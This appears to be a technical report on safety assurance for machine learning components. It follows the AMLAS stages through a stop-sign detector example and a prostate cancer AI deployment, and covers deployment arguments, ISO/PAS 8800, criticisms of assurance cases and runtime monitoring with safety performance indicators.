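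Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold. They propose calculating distances from the video and showing that an overlap poor enough to violate the precision requirement also violates SR3. As worded, this would show that any detector that meets SR3 also meets MLR1, but the safety case needs to show the converse, that any detector that meets MLR1 also meets SR3.

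The relevant claim in the AMLAS argument is that the machine learning requirements are a valid development of the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest supporting it with expert review or by simulating a system that meets the machine learning requirements. The simulation would be most useful with the worst detector that the requirements permit, such as the one that never detects a particular tenth of the signs. A simulation with a typical detector could go well without revealing the gap between the two sets of requirements.

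A simpler solution is to measure what the safety requirements specify: the share of frames in which the detector finds each sign, the false alarms per frame in ordinary driving, and the position error in metres. The team should measure these at the confidence threshold the car will use. Average precision covers all thresholds, so a detector with an excellent score can still miss many signs if its threshold is too high.

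Average precision remains a convenient way to compare candidate models, but Paterson and colleagues do not rely on it alone. They say that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and they check SR1 and SR2 directly when choosing among candidates. They also list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

### What the modelling stages add

The next three stages of AMLAS produce the evidence most people have in mind when they call a model "tested", and each stage adds claims that deployment relies on.

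In the data management stage, the team claims that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance and completeness connect the data to the operational context, and earlier sections described how German images and missing weather conditions can weaken those two claims. Accuracy concerns the labels, which in the worked example are boxes that must enclose the whole stop sign even if something hides part of it. The evidence is that staff had training and somebody checked a random sample of boxes. But Paterson and colleagues describe training on partly hidden vehicles, so a reviewer should ask whether it also covered signs.

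Balance can conflict with relevance. The team wants equal numbers of images of each sign in the highway code, so it merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus images of speed limits. This helps the model learn uncommon signs, but the dataset does not match the mix of signs on any real road. Anyone who needs an error rate for the road has to reweight the results by how often each sign appears there.

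In the model learning stage, the team claims that the model type, its parameters and the development process are suitable, and that the chosen model meets its requirements on the internal test data. The evidence for suitability is a log of decisions. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a network used in an autonomous truck, because driving scenes look similar from both vehicles. Reusing the network is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it also makes a claim about context, since a truck's camera may sit higher and capture signs from a different angle.

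In the verification stage, the team claims that the test data are sufficient to verify the *intent* of each requirement in the operating context, and that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one. Intent matters because the detector that misses a tenth of signs satisfies MLR1 as written, but a verifier who asked what MLR1 was for would reject it.

Mathematical proofs also need supporting claims. DeepCert, the tool in the worked example, can prove that fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer on any image in the verification set. The proof applies only to those images and to a mathematical description of fog. The AMLAS template therefore includes a claim that the formal model adequately represents both the network and its environment. Paterson and colleagues say that such proofs do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial products.

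### Evidence that would refute the early claims

A team can look for these dependencies systematically. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) models the development life cycle as a set of artefacts, the information that flows between them and the steps that transform them. It uses this model to identify where hazardous errors could enter, and proposes measures to control them.

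For the taxi company, such an exercise might produce the following table. The last column matters most after release, because it lists what the people who run the service should look for.

| Early claim | What deployment assumes | Field evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: a driverless service in this town can be safe enough | Some set of operating rules makes the risk tolerable | Dangerous incidents continue at the lowest practical speed |
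| Success criterion: punctual trips mean a good service | Good business figures do not hide unsafe driving | Punctuality improves while missed signs per 1,000 miles increase |
| Assumption: cars pass about 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles | The permitted miss rate per sign is strict enough | Route logs show 1,000 signs per 1,000 miles |
| Constraint: a cheap computer is adequate | The detector answers in time for the car to brake | Processing delays exceed the allowance in busy streets |
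| Target: finding stop signs tells the car where to stop | The labels match what a sensible driver would obey | Cars stop for a sign on the back of a lorry |
| Requirements: a score of 0.90 implies SR1 to SR3 | A detector with that score is safe in this car | Road images give a score above 0.90, but some signs go undetected in every frame |
| Data: the images are relevant and complete | The model has learned from conditions like those on the road | Misses cluster in a condition with few or no training images |
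| Model: the chosen model meets its requirements | The test results apply to the installed copy | The installed copy fails on the verification images |
| Testing: the test platform represents the car | The same image gives the same answer in both | A recorded image gives different answers in the car and the laboratory |

Some of this evidence is easy to collect. Counting the stop signs on a route takes an afternoon. Missed signs are harder to find because the detector's log has no entry for them, so somebody has to compare the log with a map or review the video.

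One contradicted claim can affect several others. If the cars pass five times as many signs as expected, the company has to tighten SR1, and the team has to revise MLR1, check whether it has enough data for the stricter limit and test the model again. If only the test platform was wrong, the team can leave the requirements and training data unchanged.

### A prostate cancer system in three hospitals

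Paterson and colleagues give a real example of deployment leading a team back to the first stage. They report that deploying an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. The underlying study's account is more complicated.

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the Paige Prostate Suite, which helps pathologists read digital images of biopsy slides. One part of the software classifies a slide as benign or suspicious. For a suspicious slide, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer and provides a tissue map that fogs out everything else. Another part grades the cancer. Regulators had already approved the software for the British market when three hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced it in a study.

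The researchers mapped how biopsies and information moved through a hospital. At each step, they asked what would happen if an output was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards this way and compared them with the hazard log from the software's development.

Paterson and colleagues give an "under-annotated" tissue map as an example of a new hazard. The software correctly flags the slide as cancerous, but the map leaves out part of the tumour. Because the software calculates the tumour's length from the map, it would also under-report that length. According to Jia and colleagues, however, the development log already contained a general hazard of false quantification or grading, and the under-annotated map is a more precise version of it. Their published cases from the hospital include a map that marked too much tissue, but none that marked too little. The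 example therefore shows a vague hazard being made specific, which is useful but less striking than finding a new one.

One hospital introduced a cause of error itself, which is a better example of something new. It did not want the software to have direct access to patients' identities, so its systems removed them from the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mistake in matching could give a patient someone else's result. A developer could foresee mismatches in general, but not this hospital's procedure. To prevent mismatches, the hospital's IT specialists added a unique link for each patient. The researchers judged that the new safeguard and the new risk roughly cancelled out.

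Deployment also changed the assessment of an older hazard, in which the software correctly flags a slide but marks a benign spot as the most suspicious. In an earlier study without the tissue map, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign after looking at the benign spot the software had marked. In the hospital, the software made the same kind of error on a slide with a 0.6-millimetre area of cancer, but the tissue map included the cancer. Jia and colleagues now rate the hazard's severity as negligible, but say they would have to revise the rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

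Jia and colleagues considered an under-annotated tissue map unlikely and its consequences minor, so by their criteria it required no action beyond the existing controls. A serious problem with the map would affect every stage of AMLAS. The team would add the hazard to the system analysis and set a safety requirement, such as a limit on how much of a tumour the map may omit. It would then need a metric for the omitted area, and test slides on which experts had outlined the whole tumour. The training labels could not be used for this, because the developers had trained the cancer detector using only the overall diagnosis for each slide.

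These ratings are judgements by a team with clinical, AI and safety expertise, not measured frequencies. Two of the seven researchers worked for Paige, and the safety case still lacked evidence for its lowest-level claims. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting in the Articulate Pro study* (2026) has since reported some measurements from the wider study, which covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. In some phases, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the software's output, and the researchers recorded disagreements for review. Seeing the output led to a changed diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and the Articulate Pro researchers thought five of the changes could affect treatment. This procedure is good at revealing disagreements, but it cannot show whether pathologists would become less careful if they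 saw the software's answer first.

### When the context changes between phases

The prostate team went back to its hazard analysis because a hospital differed from what the developers had expected. CASP-DM, the context-aware version of CRISP-DM from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, tries to plan for such differences from the start. It adds work to every phase:

- **Business understanding:** decide whether the model will have to work in several contexts, and which changes to expect.
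- **Data understanding and preparation:** collect data that represent those contexts, and choose how to describe a context, for example by location and time.
- **Modelling:** build a model that can adapt to them.
- **Evaluation:** check that the results cover every context that matters to the business.
- **Deployment:** monitor whether the contexts are still within the expected range, and return to an earlier phase if they are not.

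When the context changes, the team can retrain the model, revise part of it, or keep it and adapt its inputs or outputs to the new context. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the last option reframing. It requires a model that retains more information than its first context needs, and a way to measure the context.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a bicycle rental company in Valencia that wants to predict how many bicycles each station will have in three hours. The company has more than two years of data from 200 stations but only a month from 75 new ones. A solution based on reframing predicts demand at a new station by combining models from nearby old stations. They report that this worked better than retraining.

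The taxi company could reframe its detector by lowering the confidence threshold on faster roads, where a missed sign is more dangerous. The detector would find more signs there but also raise more false alarms, and a needless stop is more dangerous at speed too. The company would therefore have to revisit SR1 and SR2 and set new limits for those roads before choosing the threshold, and it would need new test results. CASP-DM does not cover this work. Its criteria concern business success, and a bad prediction in its Valencia example leaves a customer without a bicycle, which is not a safety hazard.

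Planning ahead works only for changes that somebody has thought of. A team that expects new towns and speed limits can collect data for them in advance. If a hospital unexpectedly insists on removing patients' names, the team using its data has to work out which earlier claims depended on the names, and a written record of those claims makes this much easier.

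## How a deployment claim is argued

After a detector passes its tests, the team must still argue that it will meet its safety requirements in the car. AMLAS divides this argument into claims about the equipment, the tests and what happens after release. Other arguments start from a limit on acceptable risk or a calculated probability of error.

### The AMLAS deployment pattern

In the sixth stage of AMLAS, the team logs its deployment assumptions, which are the beliefs about the model's platform, inputs or use that the test evidence depends on. The team then checks the real platform against the log, tests the integrated component and fills in a GSN template. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to repeat this work for every later update.

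The template has six goals:

- **G6.1 (top goal):** The deployed component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it.
- **G6.2 (supports G6.1):** Any differences between the actual hardware or software and what the developers assumed do not compromise those requirements.
- **G6.3 (supports G6.1):** Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient.
- **G6.4 (supports G6.1):** A through-life process will ensure acceptable management of any violated assumptions during operation.
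- **G6.5 (supports G6.3):** The integration tests are sufficient to check the assumptions about the target system.
- **G6.6 (supports G6.3):** The component passes those tests.

G6.2 allows differences as long as the team shows that they are harmless. For example, if the car has a newer version of a software library, the team can verify that it is compatible with the old one. G6.5 and G6.6 are separate because a component can pass a bad test. If the test plan consisted of ten photographs taken in sunshine, the team could easily support G6.6 but could not support G6.5.

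The only evidence in the published diagram is a validation report on the platform, a test plan and the test results. None of these supports G6.4, which has only a context node referring to the assumptions log. Paterson and colleagues write that the log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. But a list of assumptions can at best identify what to monitor. It does not show that anyone would notice a violation or know how to respond, and it cannot reveal an assumption that nobody recorded.

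A team that completes the template has therefore argued that the system is safe on the day of release, but not that it stays safe afterwards. Since G6.1 depends on G6.4, a reviewer should treat the top goal as unfinished. Paterson and colleagues list how to develop monitoring mechanisms as an open question.

Monitoring results are not available before release, but other evidence is. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) divides a similar claim into two: that technical measures detect and limit new problems, and that procedures resolve them. To test the first, the taxi company could smear mud on a camera at a test track and check whether the car detects the obstruction. To test the second, it could hold an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. and record how long the staff take to recall the fleet.

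### Compressing the stop-sign detector

In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer is the device the team specified, but the software differs. The developers used the TensorFlow library, while the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version that stores the model's weights less precisely (quantisation).

Suppose each of the detector's weights is stored in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves 256 possible values. If the weights in one layer range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.004. Many of these errors cancel out, but together they might still reduce the detector's confidence in a faded sign from 0.51 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector would no longer report the sign.

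The team therefore reruns the verification tests on the car's computer to show that the compressed model still meets SR1 to SR3, the requirements on missed signs, false alarms and position. An overall score can hide a serious loss, as in this invented result for 10,000 images with a stop sign nearby:

| | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in low light (1,000 images) | 50 (5%) | 150 (15%) |
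| Missed in other conditions (9,000 images) | 250 (2.8%) | 250 (2.8%) |
| Missed overall | 300 (3%) | 400 (4%) |

The compressed model still meets SR1's overall 5% limit, but it misses three times as many signs in low light. The team should compare the two models under each condition before claiming G6.2.

The team also needs tests with the live camera and with the computer's other programs running. If the detector handles ten images a second on its own but only four when the route planner is running, it gets about 15 chances to find a sign at 30 mph instead of 37. The completed argument might look like this:

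| Goal | Claim for the detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G6.2 | The smaller library does not compromise SR1 to SR3 | Device inspection; comparison of both models in each condition |
| G6.5 | The tests cover every assumption in the log | Test plan with each test linked to an assumption |
| G6.6 | The compressed detector passes on the device | Results with stored images and with the live camera |
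| G6.4 | Staff and software will handle violated assumptions | None named in the template; the company could add fault tests and drills |

Even then, G6.1 concerns only one component. Paterson and colleagues leave system-level testing and safety assessment to other guidance, including York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), which covers the safety case for a whole autonomous system in any industry. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises earlier templates for machine learning for not fully explaining how their arguments fit into a system's safety case. It adds that filling them in by hand may be impractical for a system with many learned components.

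### A numerical target and reasonable effort

Another structure divides the top claim in two. The team argues that the detector meets a numerical safety target, and separately that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Neither claim is enough alone. Suppose the best available detector misses one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have done everything practicable, but a car that regularly fails to give way is still unsafe. Another detector might just meet its target even though one more day of work would halve its errors. The target limits errors regardless of how hard the team has tried, and the second claim requires the team to keep improving the detector while the improvements are worth their cost.

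The target has to come from some principle of acceptable risk:

- **Minimum endogenous mortality:** the system must not add significantly to the risk of death people already face. This usually leads to very low permitted failure rates.
- **At least as good overall:** the system must be as safe as comparable existing ones. This is hard to apply when no comparable system exists.
- **Positive risk balance:** automated vehicles must cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This can permit a higher failure rate than the mortality principle.

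Evidence from training and evidence from independent testing support different claims. Work done during training can show that the developers made a reasonable effort, but it cannot establish an error rate, because they are fitting the model to the data they measure it on. Nobody can say in advance how many model designs a careful team should try, so the team keeps searching until the improvements level off. Independent testing supports only the claim that the model meets its numerical target, and it needs a stated level of confidence, which determines the sample size.

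Specification and operation matter to both claims. The specification defines the target application scope, and if actual use leaves that scope, the test evidence no longer applies. Suppose the company moves its cars to a town where the stop signs hang above the road. The detector may be just as good there, but the earlier error rate is no longer evidence of that, so the safety argument needs to include a way for the company to detect that the scope has changed.

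The claim of reasonable effort can also fail when neither the car nor the town has changed. If a cheap new camera would prevent most misses in glare, the remaining risk may no longer be as low as reasonably practicable.

This structure makes the standard of safety explicit, but both claims are still hard to prove. Engineers know too little about how much each safety measure reduces risk to show that they have chosen the best combination. Operational data can improve that knowledge, but only after the first cars are on the road.

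### A reliability claim from an operational profile

Dong and colleagues provide a way to calculate the probability that a model misclassifies its next input. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input will fall in cell *i*.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the share of inputs in cell *i* that the model gets wrong, by testing many slightly different inputs.
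4. Combine the estimates and their uncertainties.

The overall probability of misclassification is

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

This is the same kind of weighted average as an error rate over different weather conditions, but the cells are much smaller, and λᵢ also reflects how easily a small disturbance changes the answer.

In the simplest demonstration, the inputs were points in a square, which Dong and colleagues divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated a misclassification probability of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.490%. The model's ordinary test error was 1.8%, almost four times as high. One possible reason is that the method treats the model's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data. A model that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell therefore appears to make no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption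 if the model performs very badly in some regions.

Real images need a further approximation. For an underwater robot, researchers compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, estimated the operational profile in that smaller space and tested only a random sample of cells. They also tried the method on a small ground robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Training this detector to resist deliberately misleading images reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability results suggested that such training can do more harm than good, which a test of robustness alone could have missed.

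The calculation depends on seven assumptions, and several may fail in deployment. It assumes that the data represent the operational profile, which a dataset balanced for training does not. It assumes that inputs are evenly spread within each cell, although real variations in light may not be. It also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The small gap between 0.489% and 0.490% shows how precise the calculation is if the assumptions are true, and does not include the uncertainty about whether they are.

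Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a dangerous event, to connect the probability of misclassification to a safety claim. Suppose the car drives through a junction only if the detector misses the sign and the map omits it. If these failures have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and are independent, both occur at about 1 in 100,000 junctions. The calculation can be wrong at roadworks, where the failures may not be independent because a new temporary sign may be both hard to recognise and absent from the map. The researchers' detailed safety argument covers only classification, and they leave the position, timing and tracking of objects to future work.

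| Structure | What it can establish | What it assumes about use |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS stage 6 | The component meets its requirements on the target platform | The log contains the assumptions that matter, and someone will manage violations |
| Target and reasonable effort | The error rate is below a limit, and further measures are not worth their cost | Use stays within the tested scope |
| Operational profile (Dong and colleagues) | An upper bound on the probability of misclassifying the next input | The estimated profile and correct answers match those in use |

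A team could use Dong and colleagues' calculation to support the numerical target, and AMLAS to argue that the result still holds on the car's computer.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

All three structures are vulnerable to doubts that nobody has raised. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, make such doubts part of the case and call them defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true.

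For each defeater, the team can add a new claim, find new evidence or explain why the doubt does not apply. Bloomfield and colleagues list common defeaters for machine learning, including unrealistic simulations, unrepresentative data and scores that do not measure safety. They suggest responses such as comparing simulations of different quality or linking each score to the hazard analysis. Their only suggestion for the difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics is further research.

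Suppose the taxi company makes the following context claim:

*While carrying passengers, the cars use the detector only on surveyed town roads, at up to 30 mph and in visibility of at least 200 metres. A car that meets other conditions stops safely.*

Reviewers might raise three defeaters:

| Defeater | Answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: in a trial, a car followed a diversion onto an unsurveyed 40 mph road | New software makes the car stop safely and call for help. It worked in 200 simulated diversions and 20 on a test track | The map may wrongly mark a road as surveyed |
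| Undercutting: the visibility readings come from an airport eight miles away, and fog often forms by the river | The company keeps cars off the riverside road until it has a winter of local readings | Fog may spread to other roads |
| Undercutting: the road survey is six months old | Staff compare recordings from the cars with the survey every week, and the council gives notice of planned works | Emergency works can begin without notice |

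The answers differ in strength. If the 220 diversion trials were independent and realistic, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1.4% with 95% confidence. That bound may be too weak if diversions are common. The answer about fog is stronger because it removes the doubtful road from the claim, although the company loses some passengers. With weekly comparisons, the survey may be wrong for up to a week, so the car also needs a safe response to unexpected roadworks.

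### How much confidence the context deserves

Burton and Herd use an existing method to examine confidence separately in an argument's asserted context, asserted solutions and asserted inferences. In the taxi example, the road survey is part of the context, and an out-of-date survey weakens it. The visibility readings are a solution, the GSN word for evidence, and they are less relevant because they come from a distant airport. The inference is the step from these facts to the conclusion that the cars will stay within safe conditions.

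A confidence argument about the operational context has to show that the description of the context is probably true, that the team has identified the remaining gaps, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. The survey supports only the first claim, so the team also has to find out what has changed since the survey and whether the changes matter.

Doubt about the context can weaken other claims. In Burton and Herd's analysis of pedestrian detection, nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like. This also weakens any claim that the system will recognise when an input is unfamiliar, because that claim depends on a definition of familiar inputs. Burton and Herd suggest restricting the environment or requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. Changing the requirement this way may achieve more than collecting more evidence for a definition that will always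 be incomplete.

Some teams quantify their confidence in each claim. If reviewers have a 1% doubt about G6.2, 2% about G6.3 and 20% about G6.4, their confidence that all three are true must lie between 77% and 80%. The lower figure applies if the doubts never overlap, and the upper one if they overlap as much as possible. More integration tests could barely raise this confidence, because most of the doubt concerns what happens after release. But Burton and Herd warn that such calculations rely on uncertain and subjective confidence values. The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether 77% confidence is enough.

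Burton and Herd also think current methods cannot produce a convincing argument when the environment, the task and the model's behaviour are all highly uncertain. A well-understood model may be acceptable in a complicated environment, and an opaque model may be acceptable if its task is simple and well defined. For a driverless taxi, they would favour starting under tight restrictions and relaxing them as evidence accumulates.

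### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The car industry has turned some of these ideas into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a 2024 specification that complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a team should first decide which parts of its system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new specification. The paper's case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge uses only these two documents, because the system has no complex sensors.

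Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out the main requirements and applies many of them to a traffic-sign detector. Several bear directly on deployment:

- The team has to identify differences between the development environment and the computer that will run the model, and evaluate how they could affect safety.
- It has to test the component alone and after integration.
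- Validation has to confirm that the model meets its safety requirements as part of the larger system.
- The team has to tell the vehicle's developers about any requirement the model does not meet, or meets for only some inputs.
- It has to set safety requirements that support protective measures during operation.

These requirements largely overlap with G6.2 and G6.3. Reporting known weaknesses is especially useful because the vehicle's designers can then compensate for them. If the detector fails in thick fog, for example, they can prevent the car from driving in it.

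Hawkins, who helped to devise AMLAS, published nearly the same stop-sign example, but it stops at verification and does not show how to complete the deployment argument. He assumes that other work deals with faults in the computer and states that the example does not cover every requirement. A team can learn from the example how to connect requirements, data and test results, but it includes no worked comparison of the two environments and no plan for operation.

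The example's data argument also has a gap. Hawkins says the images should reflect where the camera is mounted on the vehicle, but he defends the use of a different camera for the same reasons as Paterson and colleagues, and none of those reasons concerns the camera's position.

Hawkins includes one practical safeguard. Software in front of the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This helps only with faults that the software can measure, so a sharp, bright photograph of an unfamiliar sign would pass.

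Other papers find ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for each component. This has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a human to take over. Without those targets, a carmaker can follow the component process carefully and still not know what error rate to aim for. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification's solutions insufficient for the problems of large language models in vehicles, such as slow responses.

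### Criticisms of assurance cases

Safety engineers also disagree about assurance cases in general. One objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. The author of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, and so can easily overlook evidence of danger. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports Leveson's argument that developers should instead try to show when the system can become unsafe.

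*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that the bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they are usually involved only occasionally and towards the end. The paper recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and recording them, much as engineers record hazards. The team can also write a counter-case, which is an assurance case for the opposite of its main claim. For the taxi company, this would be the best available argument that its service is unsafe.

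This is a good reply if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. A team under pressure to release a product can pick a few easy doubts and answer them all. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts to find defeaters, which should make it harder to pick only easy ones. The people writing the counter-case could also report to someone other than the project manager.

The best-known example of paperwork replacing analysis is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) attributes the fire to leaking fuel touching an exposed hot pipe. The safety case had been completed the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 but missed the main dangers,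 according to passages from Haddon-Cave's official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. His review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

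The same review contains the main reply to this criticism. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. On this view, the method failed because people applied it badly. That is persuasive for the Nimrod, where a known arrangement of pipes could be inspected, but less reassuring about the method itself, because a useful safety process has to work in organisations with deadlines and overconfident managers. A driverless car company could make the same mistake by treating a million uneventful miles as a reason to stop looking for hazards.

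There is also little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. Paterson and colleagues point to the long use of assurance cases in industries that require them. This shows that regulators find them useful, but those industries also have strict design rules, trained staff and accident investigators, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the assurance cases. A fair comparison would need similar systems with and without assurance cases, and serious accidents are too rare for a small trial to reveal a difference.

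Researchers could more easily test whether assurance cases help people find mistakes. They could plant faults in the design of a driverless car, such as an untested software library or a survey of the wrong roads, then give all reviewers the same documents but only some of them a structured case. If the reviewers with the case found more of the faults, that would support the main practical argument for assurance cases, but it would not show how many accidents they prevent.

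## Keeping the context claim valid after release

The AMLAS template specifies no evidence for its goal about managing violated assumptions. The team can collect some from the service after release, so it needs to decide what to measure and how bad a measurement has to be before someone acts.

### Performance, scope and requirements

"Monitoring" can mean three different activities, and a team that does one of them well may neglect the others.

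| What the team monitors | Example for the stop-sign detector | What the team needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Signs missed per 1,000 passed | The correct answer for each sign | A limit that is too lenient for the route |
| Scope | Minutes driven in visibility below 200 metres | Written limits, and a way to measure each one | A model that fails inside its limits |
| Requirements | Stop signs per 1,000 miles of route | A record of the assumptions behind each requirement | Faults in the model or the car |

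If the taxi company moves its cars to the district with five times as many stop signs, the detector's performance will look normal and the cars will still be in scope. The company would have to count signs per mile to discover that the requirement has become too weak.

Scope is easy to monitor when the limit is a speed or a location, but it is harder to check whether an image resembles the training data. Software designed to detect unfamiliar images might flag a harmless new advertising board and miss a stop sign on the back of a lorry because the image looks ordinary.

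### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, connects measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. The standard separates SPIs from ordinary performance indicators, such as the average wait for a taxi (Herd and Heinemann, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

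Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, considers a violated SPI a sign of a fault in the safety case even if nobody was hurt. For example, if a car drives through an empty work site at 3 a.m., the claim "our cars do not enter closed lanes" is false, just as it would be if the car had hit a barrier.

Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as crashes or interventions by a human driver. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, may reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. A company needs both, because crashes are too rare to reveal a problem in time, and low-confidence detections may be only weakly related to crashes.

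The taxi company claimed that its cars use the detector only on surveyed roads, at up to 30 mph and in visibility of at least 200 metres, and that they stop safely otherwise. It could attach these indicators:

| Part of the claim | Indicator | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed roads only | Trips that include an unsurveyed road | One |
| The survey is current | Differences between the survey and the cars' weekly recordings | More than two per 100 miles |
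| Adequate visibility | Time spent driving after visibility falls below 200 metres | More than one minute |
| A safe stop otherwise | Failed stops, on the road or in weekly tests | One |

These thresholds are invented, and the company would have to justify each one. The one-minute limit, for instance, is reasonable only if a car can safely drive for a minute in thickening fog.

### Dynamic safety cases

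In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which a team revises throughout the system's life in a cycle of four activities: identifying the sources of uncertainty, monitoring them, analysing the data and responding. The response might be a new speed limit, a corrected claim or a decision to stop the service.

In a later version from 2024, which Herd and Heinemann summarise, Denney and Pai use counts from operation to update the probabilities of individual failures, then recalculate the risk for the whole system. In the earlier example, a car drives through a junction only if the detector misses the sign (1 in 1,000) and the map omits it (1 in 100). If the map figure came from 10 omissions at 1,000 junctions, and staff then find 30 omissions at the next 1,000, the combined estimate is 40 in 2,000, or 1 in 50. The risk at each junction therefore doubles from 1 in 100,000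 to 1 in 50,000.

Even this may be too optimistic. If the map became worse on a particular date, say because the council began a large building programme, the current omission rate is 3%, and including the older data makes the estimate too low. An update method has to assume something about how long old evidence remains relevant.

The team also has to choose what to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggested in 2023 that engineers write down possible challenges to each claim in the safety case, known as defeaters, and work out what evidence of each would look like during operation. This gives the team a list of things to measure.

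### Updating confidence in a cone detector

Herd and Heinemann give a full numerical example of such an update. Their system helps a car recognise motorway construction sites, and part of it detects traffic cones in camera images. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator.

They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* count against it, then

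b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations and shrinks towards 0 as they accumulate, whether they support or contradict the claim. This representation comes from subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs.

Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones in the test data and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann thought this uncertainty was too low, because nobody knew how good the test data were, so they increased it by hand.

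During operation, software checks each image for cones within a set distance. If the detector misses at least half of them, the image counts as a violation. The software groups the images into separate windows of ten and uses the same formulas to form an opinion about each window. It then updates the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the current opinion about the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window, and ω′ is the updated opinion. The symbol ⊕ adds the new observations to the old ones. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns the window's violations into a challenge to the claim. The symbol ⊠ applies this challenge by moving some of the claim's belief to disbelief, without changing its uncertainty.

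Suppose that the team starts with evidence worth 94 successes and 4 failures, and that the challenge moves a share of the belief equal to the window's disbelief. With three violations in ten images, that share is 3/12, or a quarter.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.940 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| After a window with no violations | 0.945 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| After a window with three violations, before the challenge | 0.918 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
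| The same window, after the challenge | 0.689 | 0.293 | 0.018 |

A clean window raises belief by half a percentage point, while a bad one lowers it by 25 points. Ordinary Bayesian updating would stop at the third row, but Herd and Heinemann added the challenge because they think a safety violation calls for a prompt response and a few seconds without one prove little. The resulting belief is better suited to triggering an alarm than to estimating the probability that the detector is safe.

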